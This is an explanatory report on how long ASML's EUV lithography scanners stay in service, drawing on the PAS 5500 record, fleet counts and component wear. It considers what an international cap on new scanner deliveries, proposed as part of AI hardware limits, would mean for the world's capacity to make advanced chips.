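# How long EUV lithography machines last, and what a cap on new ones would do to the fleet

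## What is an EUV scanner, and why would a cap make its service life matter?

An EUV scanner prints the finest patterns on computer chips using extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. One Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV scanner that chipmakers use in production. These scanners print the processors in recent smartphones and most of the chips that train and run large AI systems, so they are an obvious target for an international limit on AI hardware. If such a limit stopped new deliveries, chipmakers would have only the scanners already in their factories. The number of advanced chips the world could print each year would then depend on how long those scanners last and why their owners give them up.

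### How a scanner prints a chip

Chipmakers start with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon coated with light-sensitive resist. Inside the scanner, optics project a shrunken image of a mask's pattern onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps over one small field after another (hence "scanner"). Other machines then develop the resist and etch the pattern into the material beneath, and the wafer returns for its next layer. A leading-edge chip has dozens of layers, and the critical ones must line up to within about a nanometre.

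How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a relation that optical engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ reflects how much a chipmaker can sharpen the image with masks, resist and illumination, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for regular lines in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older and far more numerous kind, use 193 nm light and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises their NA to 1.35. Their wavelength divided by NA is about 143 nm, and multiplying by the minimum k₁ of 0.25 gives a resolution limit of about 36 nm. For a standard EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, wavelength divided by NA is about 41 nm. ASML states a resolution of 13 nm for these machines, which implies a k₁ of roughly 0.32.

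Air and glass both absorb light at EUV's short wavelength, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors instead of passing through lenses as a DUV beam does. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

Chipmakers therefore use EUV only where it justifies its cost and print the remaining layers with DUV. Even on the 3 nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, EUV prints only a handful of critical layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. (A node is a generation of chip technology, and its name in nanometres no longer measures anything on the chip.) In 2025, ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners and 131 immersion DUV scanners, the kind with the film of water.

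Chipmakers can make some advanced chips without EUV. With only DUV machines, they can split one layer across several exposures, a method known as multi-patterning, to print features finer than a single exposure allows. At the 7 nm node this can take up to 34 patterning steps, against nine with EUV, Tom's Hardware reports, and every added step takes time and creates another chance of defects. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made 7 nm phone processors for Huawei this way. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes EUV as a requirement for modern AI chips and Huawei's output as a fraction of what the American-led industry makes. Elsewhere, the institute says Huawei is close to producing millions of advanced AI chips on older machines. The two statements are consistent if "requirement" means that EUV is needed to make such chips cheaply and at the largest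 scale, which is the sense in which leading-edge chips need it. Most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants support, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

ASML's standard EUV models carry the prefix NXE. It offers the NXE:3400C for the 7 and 5 nm nodes, the NXE:3600D for 5 and 3 nm, and the NXE:3800E for 2 nm. The newer models are also faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the 3600D processes 160 wafers an hour, while the 3800E processes 195, can be upgraded to 230, and costs roughly $180 million. The EXE models, or High NA machines, raise the aperture to 0.55 and improve the resolution to 8 nm. An EXE:5200B costs about $380 million. Intel uses High NA in volume manufacturing and TSMC is still working on it, according to TechInsights'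 *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter.

ASML's monopoly may not last forever. A Chinese EUV prototype has made headlines, but the think tank CNAS (2025) notes that lithography machines take years to become commercially viable and that chipmakers struggle to fit new ones into their processes.

### Three lifetimes

A scanner's lifetime can mean three things. Its physical life is how long it can still print to specification, given repairs and parts. Its economic life is how long some owner finds it worth running. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner writes off its cost.

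Physical and economic life often differ, and a scanner can be retired for economic reasons long before it wears out. A scanner that still works perfectly may occupy floor space that a newer model would use better, since the newer model prints more wafers an hour in much the same space. Roughly, an owner keeps a machine while its yearly earnings, minus running costs, exceed what the floor space and resale money would earn in some other use. A machine that fails this test in one factory may pass it in another that uses it to print less demanding chips, so "service life" here means the time from first productive use to retirement under all the machine's owners.

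Accounting life is the easiest measure of a machine's life to find and the least useful. TSMC and Samsung write off production machinery over about five years in their annual accounts. Intel did the same until January 2023, when it raised its estimate for certain machinery to eight years, although the machines had not become more durable. For a $180 million scanner, equal yearly charges are $36 million over five years and $22.5 million over eight.

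The estimate also covers a whole class of equipment, including etchers and furnaces as well as scanners, and it counts only use by the present owner, not by later buyers. When the period ends, the depreciation charge falls to zero and the machine keeps running, often very profitably, because its owner has already booked the largest cost. The figures are also hard to apply to a cap, because a company estimates useful life on the assumption that it can buy a successor when it wants one. A five-year write-off may reflect how soon a chipmaker expects a better machine to become available, which would not happen under a cap.

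### What changes when deliveries stop

In an ordinary year ASML adds new scanners to the fleet, and a few retirements hardly matter to its size. Without deliveries the fleet can only stay level or shrink. If a constant share ℓ of the machines leaves use each year, then of N₀ machines at the start there remain, after t years,

N = N₀ × (1 − ℓ)ᵗ

At a loss rate of 1 percent a year, 90 percent of the fleet is still running after ten years, compared with 60 percent at a loss rate of 5 percent. These rates are illustrations, but they show that the size of the surviving fleet depends heavily on the loss rate, which nobody has had much reason to measure while the fleet has been growing.

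A fleet of constant size would keep printing chips every year, so the world's stock of AI chips would grow as long as new chips outnumbered those being retired. A scanner cap limits the production of new chips but doesn't remove those already in data centres, so its effect also depends on how long chips last.

The cap would also change what owners do. If a company that retires a scanner may not install another, it loses that capacity permanently, so it will repair and rebuild machines that it would otherwise have sold or scrapped. It may still retire a machine, and will do so if running it costs more than it earns.

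A rule that forbade retirement would work differently from a cap. It would require owners to keep their machines in service, even at a loss, and someone would have to decide whether an idle scanner counts as in service. It could not prevent forced losses, where damage or a missing part ends a machine's use whatever its owner wants. Few machines would leave the fleet under either rule, but under a cap owners would be reluctant to retire them because new ones are scarce. That reluctance can fade as demand for the machines' chips fades, and a replacement right, which lets an owner install one scanner for each one retired, would remove much of it at once.

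### Who has proposed limits, and why

The idea of slowing progress in computing by regulating chip factories predates the current AI boom. *Slowing Moore's Law* argued for global regulation of chip fabs (fabrication plants) to delay brain emulation, on the grounds that the most advanced plants are expensive, few and vulnerable to state action.

The most detailed recent text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large AI training runs, gathers AI chips into monitored facilities and tracks new ones from the factory onwards. Article VI, on chip production, would presume approval for sales of AI chips between member states, but each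 transfer of the equipment that makes them would need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. Members could still freely transfer equipment for making other advanced chips among themselves. An EUV scanner can print phone processors as well as AI chips, so whether its transfer needed the Council's consensus would depend largely on how negotiators classified it.

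Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip typically serves for only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity yields chips for many years. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw. They considered also decommissioning the existing chips and supply chain, which might leave a defector with a decade or more of rebuilding to do. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and because existing AI has uses worth keeping.

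Three members of the same team, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, had earlier outlined a "Chip Production Moratorium" in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). It would pause all production of new AI computing power. They cite forecasts that such power will increase tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and argue that much of the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They think rival states could easily check compliance, since they would only have to confirm that a few dozen large and fragile plants were producing no new cutting-edge chips. This is a much stronger measure than a scanner cap, because it would idle the machines already in place.

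Other proposals would restrict scanners more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines production quotas for chips with export controls on chips and the tools that make them. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026), a forum post written with help from language models, proposes halting production of AI chips for training clusters, with controls on EUV exports as one means of enforcement. Harpaz does not explain how export controls would affect the scanners that chipmakers already run, which could keep printing those chips. Stopping that production would require the post's companion measure, agreements with the fabs.

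Few proposals for international AI agreements would limit chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight and found only two that include chip production caps or export controls on chipmaking equipment: the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Fab inspections are a little more common. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists inspections to confirm that a plant has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims, which could naturally include counting its working scanners.

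### What the critics answer

Some objections concern who imposes the limit. In July 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, accepts that their worries are justified but argues that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. This objection to a Dutch or European ban does not apply to an internationally agreed cap.

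A harder objection is that countries outside an agreement would carry on. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition in control of advanced chips, fabs and cloud access does not need every country to join. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that replicating the supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. The reply is convincing for EUV but less so for AI chips in general, because Huawei and SMIC already make them with DUV machines. A cap on EUV scanners alone would push chipmakers towards multi-patterning with immersion DUV, so it would need a companion rule for those machines.

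Knaan Harpaz concedes that existing stockpiles of hardware might suffice for dangerous training runs, and that better algorithms might make a production limit irrelevant. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a scanner fleet of constant size would support more capable AI every year even if its chip output never rose. Koopmanschap and Barten add that covert fabs are infeasible today but would become feasible once a small amount of computing power is enough to be dangerous, and they suggest that inspectors track chipmaking equipment as well as chips. These objections are stronger against a scanner cap alone than against a cap within an agreement that also monitors chips.

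These proposals contain little about retiring equipment. The MIRI draft comes closest to covering it. Under Article V, a broken or surplus AI chip still counts as a working chip until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without express permission. Under Article VI, the coalition's technical body oversees the decommissioning of a chip factory, after which monitoring ends. A state that withdraws from the agreement must surrender its advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control or make it permanently inoperable. Article VI's production limits leave room to replace ageing chips, but the article has no rule for the ordinary case in which a scanner wears out while its factory keeps running. The main text of the paper by Barnett and colleagues does not mention retiring scanners, and none of the policy categories that Koopmanschap and Barten compare covers it.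 Negotiators who wanted to turn one of these proposals into a scanner cap would have to decide whether an owner may replace a worn-out scanner, what proof they would accept that it is permanently out of use, and who may take its parts.

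## How long have scanners stayed in use so far?

Most of the evidence on how long a scanner can stay in use comes from ASML's older machines. Some of them have run for more than thirty years, whereas the first EUV scanner for high-volume production shipped only in 2018. The older PAS 5500 line is especially useful evidence because chipmakers have kept using their machines even though ASML has built none from scratch since 2009, much as they would have to under a cap on new EUV scanners.

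### The record of the PAS 5500

The first PAS 5500 went to an IBM plant in Fishkill, New York, in May 1991. ASML was then a distant third in the lithography market, behind Nikon and Canon. Hofman (2021), in the company history *Three decades of PAS 5500*, credits the machine with moving ASML into second place. PAS stands for Philips Automatic Stepper, after the Dutch electronics group whose researchers began the series in the 1970s. ASML sells the PAS 5500 both as a stepper, which exposes a whole field of the wafer at once, and as a scanner, which sweeps a band of light across the field. Some versions use 248 or 193 nm light. Others use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp, which puts them just outside the usual definition of DUV, but ASML repairs and resells them in the same way.

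Hofman follows one PAS 5500 through three owners. Micron, the American memory maker, bought it in the 1990s to print the critical layers of its newest chips, with details down to 0.35 micrometres. As machines that could print finer details arrived, Micron moved its older ones to less demanding layers. Around 2000 the industry began switching from 200 mm wafers to 300 mm wafers, which the PAS 5500 could not handle, and over the next few years Micron sold off its 200 mm equipment. It sold this machine to a second chipmaker through an investment bank. The machine later returned to ASML, which upgraded it to print details of 0.28 micrometres on up to 100 wafers an hour. At the age of 25 it went to a third owner, which makes chips for virtual reality. Micron had sold it because its factories changed wafer size, and it evidently still had many years of work left.

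According to Hofman, this is a normal history for a PAS 5500. A leading chipmaker typically uses a new lithography machine for 10 to 15 years, moving it from the most critical layers to the least critical, and then sells it to a company that makes simpler chips. The industry calls this the equipment cascade. The first owner's sale is a poor guide to how long a machine will last, because more than half of its service life may remain.

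Few PAS 5500s have gone out of use, if ASML's figures are right. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, puts the number still in use at about 1,800, or around 95 percent of the series. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes nearly all of them as still active. Since 2009 ASML has made additional PAS 5500s only by buying back old ones and rebuilding them around their cores, so by 2023 the youngest cores were about 14 years old and the oldest were 32. This makes the PAS 5500 figure stronger evidence of durability than any figure for ASML's whole range, which includes young machines that raise the share still in use.

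The machines needed a life-extension programme to reach this age. ASML started it about ten years ago, when the first of them were roughly 25 years old, because electronic components had become obsolete, suppliers were ending their support, and engineers who knew the design were retiring. ASML has since redesigned critical electronics, recovered documentation, reverse-engineered old parts and tested whether new components work with the ones around them. For optical and mechanical parts, it relies on long relationships with suppliers. In 2021 it promised service until 2030 and beyond. It now promises support until at least 2035, when the first PAS 5500s will be 44.

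### Who buys an old machine

Chipmakers buy old lithography machines because most kinds of chip do not need the finest features. Accelerometers, car pressure sensors and radio tags gain little from smaller transistors. The industry calls such products "More than Moore" because their makers add functions to a chip instead of shrinking its parts. These companies want low cost and adequate speed, and a machine that Micron or Intel stopped using years ago can offer both. ASML claims that systems of this kind produce around two-thirds of the components in a recent smartphone.

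For some customers, a new scanner would be a poor substitute for an older one even at the same price. An older machine may suit the weight or height limits of an existing factory, Powers explains, and may accept wafers that newer models can't, such as thin ones or ones not made of silicon. ASML adapts PAS 5500s to three-, four- and six-inch wafers, which manufacturers use for silicon photonics, including lasers for AI data centres. These machines can also align a pattern on the front of a wafer with one on the back, which makers of tiny mechanical devices need.

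### ASML's refurbishment business

ASML began buying back PAS 5500s in 1997, six years after their launch. Its technicians in the Netherlands and Taiwan take each machine apart, clean, inspect and repair its modules, and rebuild it to its original specification. They can also upgrade it to a higher model or convert it to another wavelength. The buyer gets a new warranty, which a chipmaker selling its own surplus machine usually cannot offer. ASML now also refurbishes early models of TWINSCAN, the PAS 5500's successor, to an agreed standard of performance.

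ASML's refurbishment business is small compared with its sales of new machines. According to Powers, ASML refurbishes around 30 systems in a typical year, 20 to 25 of them PAS machines. That pace fits Hofman's statement that ASML had refurbished and resold well over 500 PAS 5500s by 2021. Powers credits this work with keeping around 95 percent of the series in use, but 500 is little more than a quarter of the 1,800 still running. Unless the total is far higher, ASML never refurbished most of the surviving machines. Ordinary maintenance and spare parts have kept those running, whether or not they changed owners.

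ASML (2026) reported selling 27 used lithography systems and 300 new ones in 2025, down from 38 used and 380 new in 2024. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 used systems sold in the first half of 2026, up from 13 in the first half of 2025. These figures cover only ASML's own sales, not machines that chipmakers sell directly to each other.

Resale revenue suggests that ASML is selling other used machines besides PAS 5500s. Used systems made up about 2 percent of its turnover in 2025, or around €650 million. Across 27 machines, that averages about €24 million each, or between €18 million and €30 million allowing for rounding. That would be surprisingly high for steppers from the 1990s. Recent immersion scanners probably account for much of the total, though a couple of very expensive machines could also have raised the average.

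### How far to trust the 95 percent

ASML gives a similar figure for its whole range in its annual report for 2025. It states that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. ASML calculates this figure itself and uses it to promote its sustainability record, so it is worth testing.

The calculation depends partly on a guess. ASML knows which machines it services, but some owners run theirs without its help. In the notes to its accounts, ASML (2025) explains that it assumes 33 percent of the machines it no longer services are still active. If s is the share of all machines sold that ASML still services, and all of those are running, then

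share in use = s + 0.33 × (1 − s)

For the result to be 95 percent, s must be about 92.5 percent. ASML would then be counting about 2.5 points of the remaining 7.5 as running and 5 as gone. This guess has little effect on the 95 percent figure, because the share in use would still be 92.5 percent if every machine without ASML service had stopped for good. A greater weakness is that the notes give no minimum amount of work for an "active" machine, so one that runs a few days a month may count as much as one that never stops.

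The age of the machines matters more. A scanner sold last year is almost certain to be running this year, so its survival is no evidence of how long scanners last. ASML sold 680 new systems in 2024 and 2025. Since more than 5,000 of its machines were active at the end of 2022, those two years account for roughly a tenth of all the systems it has ever sold.

A simple model shows how much this can distort the figure. Suppose a manufacturer has sold machines for 30 years, and every machine stops running at the same age. With level sales, that age must be 28.5 years for 95 percent of the machines sold to still be running. If sales have grown by 10 percent a year, old machines are a smaller share of the total, and an age of about 24 years gives the same 95 percent. With growth of 20 percent a year, 16 years is enough.

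ASML's unit sales must have grown much more slowly than 20 percent a year. At that rate, machines sold by 2009 would have made up less than a tenth of all those sold by the end of 2022, but PAS 5500s alone made up about a third of the machines active then. In this model, ASML's history is closer to the case of level sales, which implies lives of more than two decades. Real machines do not all stop at the same age, though, and a few early failures among many very long lives would produce the same headline figure.

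It is also unclear what ASML counts as a surviving machine. Ted Shafer, who manages its sales of mature products, told Hofman that more than 90 percent of all PAS 5500s ever built were still in use, but he included those that survive as the "recycled heart of a new system". Rebuilding a machine around the core of an old one leaves the number of working machines unchanged, while combining modules from two old machines into one reduces it by one, even though parts of both are still in use. Powers confirms that ASML buys outdated models to reuse their modules in newer ones. None of ASML's accounts separates these cases, although the difference would matter a great deal under a cap.

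Another reason for caution is that in 2023 Powers gave the same figure, 95 percent, for the PAS 5500 and for all the systems ASML had sold in 30 years. The older series should have lost a larger share than the average. Newer machines could have dropped out about as often as much older ones, but that is unlikely. More probably, both figures are loosely rounded, with the PAS 5500 somewhat below 95 percent and the newer machines somewhat above it. The safest reading is that more than nine in ten of ASML's machines are still in use in some form.

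### How many EUV scanners there are

The table shows how many EUV scanners and other lithography systems ASML sold each year, based on its *Financial performance* and its results for 2025. Each machine appears in the year ASML booked the revenue, which may differ from the year it began to print wafers.

| Systems sold | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, NXE models | 42 | 44 |
| EUV, EXE (High NA) models | 2 | 4 |
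| All EUV | 44 | 48 |
| DUV, including i-line | 374 | 279 |
| All lithography | 418 | 327 |
| of which used | 38 | 27 |

Deliveries are speeding up. ASML plans to deliver at least 60 standard EUV scanners in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

A count of the whole fleet, made public in June 2026, listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned. It came from a document ASML prepared to answer American suspicions that one of its scanners had reached China. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, and their report ran as The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* described the same document and called the 26 machines "retired".

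The figure of 314 is probably reliable. EUV scanners stay in constant contact with ASML, which says it can detect any interruption, and customers cannot move one without ASML's help. But the document was meant to show that no scanner was in China, so ASML did not need to explain when or why 26 machines had left service.

The two numbers add up to 340, which is best treated as the number of EUV scanners that have been put to use at some point, give or take a few. ASML may have built more, because a machine that has left the factory but is still being installed is neither operating nor decommissioned. The same seems true of the only EUV scanner that China's SMIC bought, which remains in the Netherlands according to Tom's Hardware.

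On that basis, 7.6 percent of EUV scanners have already left service. That is more than the about 5 percent that ASML reports for all its systems over 30 years, even though EUV scanners are much younger. Whether the higher share means that EUV machines are far less durable depends on which 26 machines left service.

### What became of the 26

Neither press account breaks the 26 down by model, owner or reason. "Decommissioned" could mean that a scanner is in storage, back at ASML, taken apart for spare parts, or scrapped, and only scrapping is clearly irreversible.

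The most likely candidates are the earliest machines. Before EUV was ready for factories, chipmakers and research centres used a pre-production model, the NXE:3100, and from 2013 its successor, the NXE:3300B. ASML dates its first system for high-volume manufacturing to 2018. Engineers used the earlier machines largely to develop the technology. Once faster and more dependable models were available, the early ones would have been expensive to keep and of little use for production. If they make up most of the 26, the count reflects how quickly the technology improved in its first years and is weak evidence about how long a production scanner lasts.

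GlobalFoundries, a large American contract chipmaker, is another possible source. It had acquired EUV scanners for a 7 nm process that it abandoned in 2018, when the scanners were nearly new. Another chipmaker may have taken them over, in which case they could be among the 314. ASML may also have taken them back, or they may have been retired. The published totals are consistent with all three outcomes. In each case, a change of business plan rather than wear ended the scanners' intended use.

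High NA machines may soon go through a similar stage. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* that by July 2025 ASML had installed five EXE:5000 scanners for research and development: two at Intel, one each at TSMC and Samsung, and one in a laboratory that ASML shares with the Belgian research centre Imec. The later production model, the EXE:5200B, prints 60 percent more wafers an hour. If the owners of the first five retire them within a few years, the number of retired EUV scanners will rise again, even though no production machine will have worn out.

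### Why these numbers do not yet give a service life

Averaging the ages at which the 26 machines stopped working would give far too low a service life. A scanner that will run for thirty years cannot yet be among the retired ones, because no EUV scanner is anywhere near that old. Similarly, the average age at death in a town that young adults founded eight years ago would be misleadingly low, because most residents haven't had time to grow old.

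Statisticians call unfinished lifetimes like these "censored". They are still informative, because a machine that has run for seven years has a lifetime of at least seven. For each age, the standard method calculates the share of machines that reached it but went out of use within the next year. Multiplying together the shares that stayed in use, up to a given age, gives the chance that a machine reaches that age. The method works well for ages that many machines have reached, but it gives no estimate for ages that none has reached.

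For production EUV scanners, that limit is about eight years. A small number of NXE:3300B development machines extend the record to 13 years. Most of the fleet is much younger. The 92 scanners that ASML sold in 2024 and 2025 make up more than a quarter of the 340. If ASML meets its target for 2026, about two-fifths of all EUV scanners will be less than three years old at the end of that year. Leading chipmakers have usually sold their DUV machines at 10 to 15 years old, an age that even the oldest production EUV scanners have not reached.

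The published totals also don't show how many of the 26 were development machines and how many were production machines. If all were development machines, no production scanner has been retired in up to eight years of use, and the record looks at least as good as DUV's. If all were production machines, about one in twelve production scanners has already been retired, at an age when a PAS 5500 would still have been with its first owner. The two cases lead to very different forecasts for a capped fleet. ASML could settle the question with a short list giving each scanner's model, the date it started work and, where it has stopped, the date and the reason.

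### Which reasons for DUV's long life apply to EUV

Until such data exist, the best approach is to ask why DUV machines have lasted so long and whether the same reasons hold for EUV. One reason that clearly holds is that chipmakers can give an older machine easier work without selling it. Micron moved its PAS 5500s from critical layers to simpler ones within its own factories, and a company that buys the latest EUV model can likewise move an older one to a less demanding layer or an older node. Chipmakers can also upgrade an EUV scanner in place. In 2025 ASML brought enough NXE:3800E machines at customers' sites up to full speed to shift a substantial part of its EUV revenue from new systems to existing ones.

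The next step in the cascade is more doubtful. A maker of sensors or power chips doesn't need 13 nm resolution and can do the job more cheaply with DUV. The natural buyers of a used EUV scanner are the companies that already run them, mainly a few contract manufacturers and the three large makers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Demand from DRAM makers is growing, and they might well take older scanners at a good price. Chinese chipmakers would probably pay more than anyone, but export controls exclude them. An EUV scanner therefore has perhaps a handful of potential second owners, compared with a large and varied group for a PAS 5500.

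This may be why an official second-hand market for EUV has yet to appear. In November 2023 Powers wrote that all the machines ASML had refurbished so far were DUV systems, although it had designed its EUV scanners with later refurbishment in mind. In September 2026 ASML's refurbished range still consisted of PAS 5500s and early TWINSCAN DUV models, though it may have rebuilt an EUV scanner privately for a customer. The delay is not very surprising, because the first production EUV machines were then only eight years old and demand for EUV capacity was strong enough for their owners to keep them.

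Running costs are a clearer difference. Hofman attributes the lasting appeal of the PAS 5500 to its low cost, small size, simplicity and robustness. An EUV scanner has none of these advantages. It weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant attention from ASML's own employees. Old EUV scanners also cost more to run than new ones. ASML reports that EUV machines use 57 percent less energy per wafer pass than they did in 2018, so a 2018 scanner that has not been upgraded uses about 2.3 times as much energy as a current model for the same work. A low-margin chipmaker could afford to run a PAS 5500 slowly, but an EUV scanner has to print valuable chips to cover its upkeep.

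ASML redesigned thirty-year-old electronics for the PAS 5500 because about 1,800 machines still depended on them. The EUV fleet is less than a fifth of that size, but each scanner is worth far more to its owner, who can afford a similar programme. ASML also has a growing interest in keeping old machines running. Service and upgrades across all its products brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales and 26 percent more than the year before. If EUV electronics become obsolete at about the same age as those of the PAS 5500, the electronics in 2018 scanners will be obsolete in the early 2040s.

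Donor machines are much scarcer for EUV. When chipmakers moved away from 200 mm wafers, they released large numbers of similar PAS 5500s, and ASML could buy one for its core or modules without taking a machine that anyone else wanted. At most 26 decommissioned EUV scanners are available for parts, and some are probably development models whose parts may not fit later ones. Once those run out, an owner who needs a part that nobody makes any more would have to take it from a working scanner.

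## Which parts of an EUV scanner wear out, and which can be replaced?

Some parts of an EUV scanner last a few weeks, while others should last as long as the machine, depending mostly on where they sit. The scanner makes its light by vaporising droplets of molten tin with a laser inside a vacuum vessel, and the tin fouls nearby parts. The light leaves through a small opening at the end of the vessel, and a series of mirrors directs it to the mask and then to the wafer. These mirrors age far more slowly than the parts near the tin, but they would be far harder to replace.

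### The laser and the droplet generator

The laser stands on the floor below the scanner. A small seed laser produces infrared pulses, and a chain of amplifiers raises them to more than 20 kW (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017, *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*). Mirrors steer the beam up into the vessel, where it hits some 50,000 tin droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres wide. A weak pulse spreads each droplet out, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits light at 13.5 nm.

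ASML has published little about how long the laser's parts last. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports thousands of hours of reliability tests on the NXE:3800E's laser, droplet generator and vessel, which probably means months rather than years. The laser consists of separate units outside the vacuum, so technicians can presumably replace a failed amplifier without disturbing the scanner above. ASML's engineers have also fitted new lasers to an existing design. By early 2016, they had produced 210 W of EUV light from a modified NXE:3300B source with a new seed laser and new amplifiers, compared with a little over 40 W from the first NXE:3300 sources in 2014.

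The droplet generator wears out much faster. It melts tin and uses gas pressure to force the liquid through a filter and a nozzle, while vibrations break the jet into droplets. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) gives the example of a nozzle 5.5 micrometres wide, so small that a speck of dirt could easily disturb the stream. Fomenkov and colleagues credit much of the generator's longer lifetime to better materials and to keeping the tin clean.

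A generator ran for around 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), a report on a talk by an ASML vice-president. At 1,000 hours each, a source running continuously would use up eight or nine generators a year. Earlier machines also had to shut down whenever the tin ran out, but the NXE:3400C, which ASML began shipping in 2019, can be refilled while it runs. The NXE:3800E has a newer generator, which Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography*, credit with part of the rise in source power to more than 500 W. Their abstract doesn't give its running time.

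### The collector mirror

The collector is a bowl-shaped mirror, 65 cm across, that gathers light from the plasma and focuses it through the opening into the rest of the scanner. It lies close to the plasma and faces upwards, so tin reaches it as vapour, fast ions and drips from the vessel walls. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) identifies the collector and the last mirror in the laser's path as the optics most prone to contamination. According to Van Kampen's slides from ASML's research department, *EUV optics lifetime* (2016), a one-nanometre layer of tin absorbs about 10 percent of the light. If the layer is a few nanometres thicker, that patch of the mirror reflects almost nothing.

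Hydrogen is the main protection. The vessel holds it at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, which is enough to slow the ions and carry away heat. The plasma and its light also split hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin to form a gas, stannane, that pumps can remove:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

Some of the stannane breaks down again on the surfaces it touches and puts the tin back. Fomenkov and colleagues express the result as

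net cleaning rate = rate of stannane formation × (1 − share redeposited)

More hydrogen would stop more debris but also absorb more EUV light, and designers already accept losing 20 to 30 percent of the light to the gas. Some tin therefore still reaches the collector, which gradually reflects less light.

The table shows how much slower this has become. The first two figures come from Fomenkov and colleagues, and the third from WikiChip Fuse. The last is calculated from a decline of 10 percent over 200 billion pulses. Chen took that number from an ASML conference talk and reported it in a forum post, *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. The right-hand column assumes a steady decline and a source that fires 50,000 times a second continuously.

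| Year of the talk | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Firing time to lose 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.6% | 4 days |
| 2017 | 0.4% | 6 days |
| 2019 | 0.15% | 15 days |
| 2021 | 0.05% | 46 days |

A collector that has lost 10 percent still works. The scanner can move the wafer more slowly to give it the same dose of light, but this reduces output, and at some point replacing the collector becomes worthwhile. ASML has since aimed for longer-lasting collectors. In an abstract published by SPIE, the optics society, its engineers describe progress "toward the one tera-pulse level", or a trillion pulses, which would take 231 days of firing at the same rate.

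Higher source power could reduce these gains. According to *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* in Tom's Hardware, ASML is developing a 1,000 W source that would vaporise about 100,000 droplets a second, almost twice as many as now. A collector that lasted the same number of pulses would then last about half as many days.

Early in the development of EUV, engineers set a lifetime target of 30,000 hours for the most critical parts of the source. That is 3.4 years of continuous running, well short of a scanner's lifetime, so they must always have expected to replace these parts several times.

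Replacing the collector has become faster. WikiChip Fuse reports that a swap once took as much as a week and by 2019 took a little over a day. For the NXE:3400C, ASML redesigned the vessel in modules, with a separate door for the collector, and Fomenkov says a swap takes under eight hours. An eight-hour swap after every 46 days of firing takes up less than 1 percent of a scanner's time. According to an ASML abstract on SPIE's site, the modular vessel and the automatic tin supply raised the machine's availability, the share of time it is ready to work. In 2019, availability was around 70 percent for the worst fifth of EUV systems and close to 85 percent for the best. By mid-2021, the range was 75 to 95 percent. Availability of 95 percent is normal for DUV systems.

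The dirty collector is harder to deal with. Scraping off a tin drop can tear the coating. Technicians can strip a mirror chemically and coat it again, but *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes this as slow and even more expensive than cleaning, and classes the collector as a consumable. Researchers have looked for faster methods. *Induction of tin pest* studies the change that makes metallic tin crumble in the cold, and *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) explores using low temperatures to clean a mirror inside the vessel.

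Tin also builds up in the vessel. Catchers and buckets collect most of it, and ASML and the Dutch supplier VDL have worked out how to retrieve, drain and reuse the buckets. The modular chamber makes cleaning easier, and heise's *EUV Lithography* reports that shaping the droplet with a first laser pulse has reduced splatter.

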